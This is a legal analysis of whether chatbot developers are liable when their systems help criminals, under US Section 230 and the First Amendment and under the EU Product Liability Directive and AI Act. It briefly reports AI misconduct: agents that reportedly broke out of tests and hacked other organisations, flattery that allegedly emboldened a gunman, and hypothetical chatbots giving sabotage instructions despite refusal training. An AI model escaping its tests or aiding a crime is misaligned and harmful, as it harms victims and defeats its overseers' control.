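Perault thinks most chatbot answers will fail the third condition because a model, unlike Twitter, drafts text for its users. Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote the statute, agrees. If ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, he said in 2023, "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026)). His co-author, the Democratic senator Ron Wyden, is also sceptical, according to *Cox and Wyden on Section 230 and Generative AI* (Jurecic, Perault and colleagues, 2023). Their opinions don't bind judges, who interpret the text Congress passed.

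People also cite a remark by Justice Neil Gorsuch at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, that this goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that it "is not protected". *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) quotes more of the transcript, which makes the remark look more tentative. Gorsuch was working through a lawyer's argument, and his next words were "let's assume that's right". The Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

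Jess Miers, a lawyer then working for a technology industry group, made the best early case for immunity in the Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She compared ChatGPT to the open comment box on Roommates.com because ChatGPT writes nothing until a user types a request. She also argued that its answers consist of information other people had put online. Courts had already protected Google's automatic summaries of search results, for example in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016).

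The argument from training data would also imply that journalists do not write their own articles, since they too draw on what other people have written. The summaries in *O'Kroley* came from identifiable web pages, whereas much of what ChatGPT writes does not appear on any web page. The argument from the prompt is better, but someone who types "plan a robbery" supplies only the purpose, and the model writes the plan.

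Miers has since changed her position. She told Reason that developers are at least partial creators of what their chatbots write, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. She still finds liability hard to justify when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards, and wants a new immunity designed for AI.

A developer could instead argue that the chatbot is the other "information content provider". The law professor Eugene Volokh objects that this would leave an injured person with nobody to sue. The argument also fits the statute poorly, because the statute defines an information content provider as a "person or entity".

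### A quotation, a summary and a plan

Suppose a burglar asks a chatbot how to get into a museum at night, and it quotes two sentences from a locksmith's post about the type of lock on the back door, with a link. This is much like a search result, and Henderson and colleagues think Section 230 would probably apply. But even an exact quotation can mislead. They describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with a medical website's list of things not to do. The system created the danger by presenting the website's words as advice.

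The chatbot might also combine the locksmith's post with visitors' reviews and a published floor plan. The developer would then have a fair argument for immunity if the burglar relied on a fact from one of those sources, but a much weaker one if he relied on something the model made up or inferred.

Finally, the burglar tells the chatbot which tools he owns and which night he is free, and it writes him a timetable. Nobody else wrote that timetable, so Section 230 probably doesn't apply, even if the timetable draws on public information. The public availability of that information may still help the developer dispute causation.

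Training can further weaken the case for immunity. Developers pay contractors to write and rate sample answers, partly to make models safer, and Henderson and colleagues point out that this makes a developer look more like a company producing its own content. It would be perverse for safety work to weaken a developer's legal protection, but the effect may be small in practice because newly composed answers probably don't qualify for immunity anyway.

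### Claims about design

Plaintiffs can also contest the second condition by bringing a claim that doesn't treat the developer as a publisher. The precedent for this is the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that let users show how fast they were moving. After a fatal high-speed crash, parents sued Snap, alleging that the filter and the app's system of rewards encouraged young people to speed. The court let the case proceed because the claim treated Snap as the manufacturer of a badly designed product.

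EFF, a digital rights group, points out that even under this decision, the parents could not have held Snap liable for showing the boys other users' videos of dangerous driving. Goldman (2021), a law professor, saw two possible readings of the decision in *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter*. Either Section 230 never applies to design claims, or it still applies when the alleged defect works through content from other people. He thought the second more likely.

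In the Florida State University case, Vandana Joshi's claim that OpenAI should have passed alarming chats to a human reviewer resembles the one in *Lemmon*, because OpenAI could have done so without changing ChatGPT's answers. Her claim that ChatGPT told the accused gunman when the student union was busy is more clearly about content. She may not need *Lemmon* for that claim, though, because if the answer was OpenAI's own content, Section 230 doesn't apply even when a claim treats OpenAI as its publisher.

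### Rulings on AI-written advertisements

The closest rulings on authorship concern advertising. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements on Facebook that used his likeness. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230, because Meta's tools might have contributed to the advertisements by optimising their appearance.

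*Bouck v. Meta* involved generative AI more directly. Investors alleged that advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had lured them into a scheme to inflate a Chinese penny stock. They said the scammers had supplied a message, and Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had written text and made images to promote it. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230. According to Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, he wrote that the scammers had inspired the language but that it "is still the creation of Meta". On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by scammers.

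Seeborg also rejected Meta's defence to the aiding and abetting claim, which was that only software had reviewed the advertisements. He reasoned that Meta couldn't plead ignorance because it had chosen to use software. Goldman objects that the judge never properly considered when screening by software gives a company knowledge. If other courts followed Seeborg, an automated alert that no employee opened would become much stronger evidence against a chatbot developer.

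In June, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* anyway, under a federal statute that bars many securities suits based on state law. The investors had argued that Meta helped write the advertisements, which turned their case into one about Meta's own false statements to buyers of shares.

Neither *Forrest* nor *Bouck* settles the question for chatbots. Seeborg had to accept the investors' allegations as true, and his decision binds no other court, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes. A chatbot may also contribute far more to its answer than an advertising tool does to a scammer's pitch, which would make the developer's case for immunity weaker than Meta's. But a scam advertisement is unlawful because of its content, while a chatbot's answer about a lock or a building may be accurate and harmless to almost everyone who reads it. The developer could therefore argue that anything criminal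 came from the user.

### Rulings on chatbots

Courts have decided cases about chatbot output without resolving whether Section 230 or free speech protects it. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google because its Bard chatbot had allegedly made false accusations of sexual assault against him. She relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later, Claims Journal (2026) reports. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court also applied defamation law and ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned users about errors. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that early suits over chatbots have mostly depended on such ordinary rules.

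In August, *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described Section 230's application to generative AI products as an issue of first impression. No later ruling appears to have settled the question for a chatbot's own answers.

Even a developer with a good Section 230 defence may now wait longer to benefit from it. According to Masnick and Beadon in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that the statute is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses the argument early will therefore usually have to litigate the rest of the case before it can appeal. The ruling covers federal courts in California, where the Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI. Masnick thinks it removes the main value of Section 230, which was to end bad cases before they became expensive.

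### State prosecutions

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so a developer prosecuted for aiding a federal crime could not use it as a defence. States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but it overrides those that are not. According to Holmes's *Section 230*, an overview written for Congress, courts have understood this to block laws that make services liable for other people's content.

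Section 230 can stop a criminal case. In 2016 a California judge dismissed pimping charges against executives of Backpage, a classified advertising site, because the state was treating them as publishers of other people's ads. Congress added an exception in 2018 that allows some state prosecutions for sex trafficking and prostitution, but it has made no similar exception for murder.

Florida's prosecutors could therefore face the same dispute over authorship as the civil plaintiffs. If OpenAI was even partly responsible for creating ChatGPT's answers, Section 230 would not prevent the state from charging the company over them. But if a judge decided that other people had provided all the information in the answers, a charge of counselling murder through those answers would probably fail, however strong the evidence of intent.

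### Bills in Congress

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to remove Section 230 protection from AI companies in civil and criminal cases. Reason (2023) inferred from the bill that the companies already had immunity, since otherwise the senators would not have needed to remove it. That inference is weak because legislators often write bills to clarify unsettled law. The bill lapsed without passing.

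Hawley later joined Democratic senator Dick Durbin in proposing the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session in January.

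Perault, who now heads AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggested a narrow immunity that would expire after two years, giving researchers time to study the harms. He feared that without protection, companies would sharply restrict their models and start-ups would stay out of the market. Developers have since released chatbots to huge numbers of people without assurance of immunity, so his fear about restricted models looks overstated. The cost of defending lawsuits may still be a problem for small companies.

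### When the First Amendment allows liability

If a chatbot's answers are the developer's own content, the developer may try to defend them as its own speech, but that defense could also fail. In August 2026 Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, held that the algorithms behind social media feeds were not the platforms' protected expression, because they mostly reflected users' interests back to them. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that companies whose AI generates new content may end up with neither Section 230 nor free speech protection. Davila's ruling is under appeal, and it concerned feeds of other people's posts, so it offers little guidance on text that a model writes.

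Incitement, the best-known exception to free speech protection, rarely fits a chatbot. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A chatbot that helps someone plan a shooting for next month isn't inciting imminent action and may not be advocating anything.

The First Amendment could be a serious problem for negligence claims. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a girl sued over a sexual assault by other children who had allegedly copied a scene in a television film. A California court held that the First Amendment barred her negligence claim because the film had not incited the attack. Developers will want courts to apply the same rule to what a model writes. Plaintiffs can cite *Weirum*, in which California's highest court rejected a free speech defence after a radio contest led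 to a fatal crash. They can also point out that a chatbot, much like a lawyer, advises one person about his own situation, and that a lawyer can be liable for careless advice even though it consists only of words.

Another exception covers speech integral to a crime, such as telling an accomplice the combination of a safe. *Rice v. Paladin*, the case about the murder manual, applied similar reasoning to detailed instructions. Courts usually require a guilty state of mind for this exception to apply. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only people who purposefully solicit or facilitate specific unlawful acts.

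Henderson and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such requirements would rule out liability in all but the most extreme AI cases. They thought the most likely exception was a company that told its staff to train a model to help with every request, including criminal ones. Their forecast has held up well for aiding and abetting, since the Supreme Court has made those claims harder to win. But they set aside product liability, which many current suits depend on. They also called proof of a developer's guilty mind "nearly impossible" at the scale of modern systems. That is less convincing in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI's staff had read the shooter's messages and discussed what to do about them.

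### Whether a chatbot's words are speech at all

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had been messaging a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

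Conway declined to accept the free speech defence at that early stage, as Futurism reported, but she did not rule that chatbot output can never be speech. She allowed Character Technologies to raise its users' right to receive information. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, criticised the order and called for a higher court to review it. FIRE argues that people make expressive choices when they build and use a chatbot, and that the public has a right to receive what it writes. The second argument is especially strong, because a state law banning chatbots from criticising the governor would restrict what citizens could read, whether or not a language model intends anything by its words.

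Even if FIRE is right that chatbot output is speech, Garcia could still have won. Fraudsters and careless lawyers also use words, and the First Amendment doesn't protect them from every claim. A court would still have to decide which rules apply to a particular harm.

Joshi's suit may force a court to make that decision. According to Law360, she argues that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct. That argument fits her claim about the lack of human review, but it fits less well with her complaint about the student union, because accurate public information normally has strong constitutional protection. It partly fits her claim that months of flattery emboldened the accused gunman. OpenAI's training choices may have made ChatGPT flattering, but the flattery could have influenced him only through what ChatGPT wrote.

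## What European law adds: the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act

In the European Union, manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, expressly extends this liability to software. Its rules start in December 2026, so no court has applied them to a chatbot yet. The AI Act regulates companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The European Commission can fine those companies, but the fines don't compensate victims.

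### Who can claim, and for what

Any individual can claim compensation, including a bystander who never used the product. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. National law determines how compensation is calculated and whether it includes pain and suffering, but it can't cap what the manufacturer owes.

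Most fraud victims fall outside these rules because the Directive does not cover "pure economic loss", meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. A pensioner who lost her savings to scam emails written by a chatbot couldn't recover the money under the Directive, though she might have a claim for a depressive illness that the fraud caused.

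If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes. European victims may therefore have a defendant within the EU, if courts accept that a representative appointed under the AI Act is an authorised representative under the Product Liability Directive.

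### When the rules start

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old directive of 1985, which did not mention software, unless they undergo a "substantial modification" after that date. Chatbots change constantly, so there may be disputes over which directive applies. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Putting a much more capable model into an existing chatbot might qualify, but the developer could reply that it had planned for such upgrades from the start.

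Member states had to pass laws implementing the Directive by 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from that date. Austria was late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament. A victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian victim would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as they can. The victim might also sue the Austrian state for the delay.

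### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect and considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning. This standard resembles California's consumer expectation test.

The recitals are introductory explanations that guide judges but can't override the articles. According to them, a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe, so terms of use that forbid crime give a developer little protection. They also provide that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. However, releasing a safer model doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

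### Whether a chatbot's answer is part of the product

American courts still disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. The Directive settles that question by treating software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. But it excludes information, and its recitals give the content of e-books and media files as examples.

The leading case on information is *KRONE* (2021), decided under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the inaccurate article did not make the newspaper a defective product. According to *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by the London barristers'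 chambers 2TG, the judges reasoned that a defect must lie in characteristics inherent to the product, and that health advice is a service. The publisher could still be liable under other rules, such as those on negligence.

A developer can argue that a chatbot's answer is also just text, harmless until a person acts on it. It would be strange to impose strict liability for a sentence written by a chatbot but not for the same sentence in an e-book.

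The victim can reply that a chatbot's answers depend on how the developer trained the model and which filters it added, whereas the newspaper would have been the same physical product with any other advice printed in it. The Directive's recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and a language model produces answers when it is executed. The Directive also treats the live traffic data in a navigation system as a component of the product, so information can be part of a product.

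The victim's argument is stronger if she complains about a safeguard, for example that the chatbot should have refused a request or ended a conversation after a threat, than if she complains only that an answer was false. A complaint about a false answer is very close to the one in *KRONE*. Criminals usually want accurate advice, so most cases about assisted crimes will concern safeguards. But an accurate answer to an innocent-looking question, such as when a building is busy, may still count as mere information.

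*KRONE* may also be a weak basis for a rule about software. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the result but not with all of the Court's arguments. A national judge can ask the Court of Justice how to apply the distinction to chatbots, but until one does, neither side can be confident of the answer. Authorship, which is central to Section 230 in the United States, matters much less here because a company's own words can also be information.

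### When a third party commits the crime

Under Article 13 of the Directive, a manufacturer owes full compensation even if a third party's act also caused the damage. Only fault by the victim, or by someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce it. A developer liable for a stabbing could not subtract the attacker's share from what it owes, as a negligent defendant in California sometimes can. It could only try to recover the money from the attacker afterwards.

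The article makes no exception for deliberate crimes. The recitals give the example of a third party exploiting a security flaw in a product, an act that is normally deliberate and criminal. So the attacker's intent alone shouldn't free the developer from liability.

But Article 13 helps only a victim who has already established a defect and a causal link. A product isn't defective merely because someone used it in a crime, as with a kitchen knife used in a murder. The developer can also point to a recital that describes reasonably foreseeable use as use resulting from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", since planning an assault may be predictable but isn't lawful.

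That is a serious argument, though probably not a decisive one. The word "lawful" appears only in a recital, in a passage about obvious malfunctions, and foreseeable use is only one of the circumstances a court considers. The AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not require the behaviour to be lawful, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. That definition doesn't govern product liability, but it makes it harder to claim that European law allows developers to ignore criminal users.

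The developer could also argue that the crime was the only legal cause of the injury. The Directive doesn't define causation, so much may depend on national law. The comparison with a hacker is also imperfect, because a criminal using a chatbot is the developer's own customer rather than someone breaking into the product. The victim's best answer, as in the hotel key example, is that the crime is the very risk the safeguard should have prevented.

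### A claim in Munich

In 2027 a man in Munich tells a newly released chatbot that he wants to hurt his neighbour, and asks how to sabotage her brakes without her noticing. The developer has trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, but it gives him usable instructions. He follows them. The neighbour crashes, breaks her leg and develops post-traumatic stress disorder.

**Damage.** Her injuries, lost wages and medical bills are all covered, and so is her car unless she used it only for work.

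**Defect.** She has the chat log from the criminal investigation, which makes her claim plausible. The court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. She could ask for safety tests on similar requests and records of earlier failures. German claimants normally get far less access to an opponent's files than Americans do, so this is a considerable advantage. The Directive also lets her rely on presumptions, which the developer may rebut:

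| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

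The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A chatbot that explains sabotage to a man who has just said he intends to commit it seems nearly as clear, but the developer will argue that the use wasn't foreseeable because it was unlawful. The claimant may be safer relying on the presumption for difficult cases. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works. She only has to show that a defect is likely, which she can probably do with the log.

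The developer might dispute causation by proving that the man was a mechanic who already knew how to sabotage a car. The presumption for technically complex cases is less useful to the claimant here, because the hard question is what he would have done without the chatbot. She can instead argue that a sabotaged car is typical of the damage caused when a chatbot explains sabotage. Her claim is strong if he knew nothing about cars and followed the chatbot's answer step by step.

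A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect lies in software that it still controls. It can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Users have been getting around chatbots' safeguards for years, so this would be hard to prove unless the man had used an entirely new technique. Some member states may exclude this defence for certain products. The neighbour has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

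On these facts she would probably win, but she would probably lose if the man had asked only how brakes work, since any learner driver might ask that and a textbook would answer it. The outcome would be much harder to predict if he had complained about her one week and asked about brakes the next.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm by imposing duties on developers. The duties that apply to every developer of a general-purpose model have little to do with crime. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

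Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to highly capable models that have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale". The 2024 text presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
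- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, which would not normally include one man's attack on his neighbour. The 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to developers' duties under the AI Act, lists four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Developers must also look for other systemic risks.

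That list clearly covers help with a nerve agent but not help with an ordinary shooting or a single burglary, and a fraud would probably have to reach many people to be covered. A developer could therefore follow the Code carefully and still do little about most of the crimes that victims are suing over.

The duty to report serious incidents goes further, because a single death can trigger it. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, among other harms. If a chatbot's advice contributed to a murder, the developer may have to report the death to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

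The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a duty to warn. A hosting service must promptly tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled. If it does, a European case like Tumbler Ridge would depend largely on whether what the staff had read was enough to raise that suspicion.

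### Fines and the first investigations

The AI Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its developer to reduce risks or withdraw it. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence is enough for a fine, whereas American prosecutors who charge a developer with aiding a murder must prove a guilty purpose.

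The first cases concern AI agents. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, because it exempts research and testing before release. A developer whose public chatbot had helped a criminal couldn't easily use that exemption.

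### How a breach could help a victim

The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, but a developer's breach of the Act may help them win under another law. The most direct way is the presumption that a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety rules. The victim would have to persuade the court that the Act's duties for AI models are product safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Someone injured by a chemical weapon could argue this if the developer had skipped the required tests. The neighbour in Munich would struggle to do so, because sabotaging one car isn't a systemic risk.

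A breach could also support a claim based on fault. In Germany, a person who culpably breaks a statute intended to protect individuals owes compensation to those it protects. Courts would have to decide whether the AI Act's duties are intended to protect individuals or only the public in general. Even if they decided that the duties protect only the public, any Commission findings of poor testing would be useful evidence of carelessness.

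Following the Code of Practice doesn't fully protect a developer either. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only official harmonised standards create a presumption that a company has complied with the Act, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the digital omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, finds that the regulation rolled back no rules already in force and banned two more practices.

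The delay matters little for the cases in this report, because an ordinary chatbot isn't usually a high-risk system and the duties on general-purpose models already apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", but her objection is that the requirements for high-risk systems are still too strict. It doesn't bear on whether the Act does enough about chatbots that help criminals.

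### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national fault law

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output led to her injury, which is often the hardest part of a case about an assisted crime.

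The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and in October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. Her answer is weak for victims because they can't claim compensation under that Act. However, the new Product Liability Directive already gives injured people much of the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal offered, so the remaining gap mainly affects people with other kinds of loss.

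Those people have to rely on national fault law, which the Directive leaves in place and which varies widely. French law generally requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and this can include purely financial loss. German law normally protects only listed interests such as life, health and property, so a fraud victim would have to prove that the developer broke a statute meant to protect people in her position or intentionally harmed her in a way that offends public policy. Two victims of the same chatbot-written scam could therefore have very different chances against the chatbot's developer, depending on which country's law applied.
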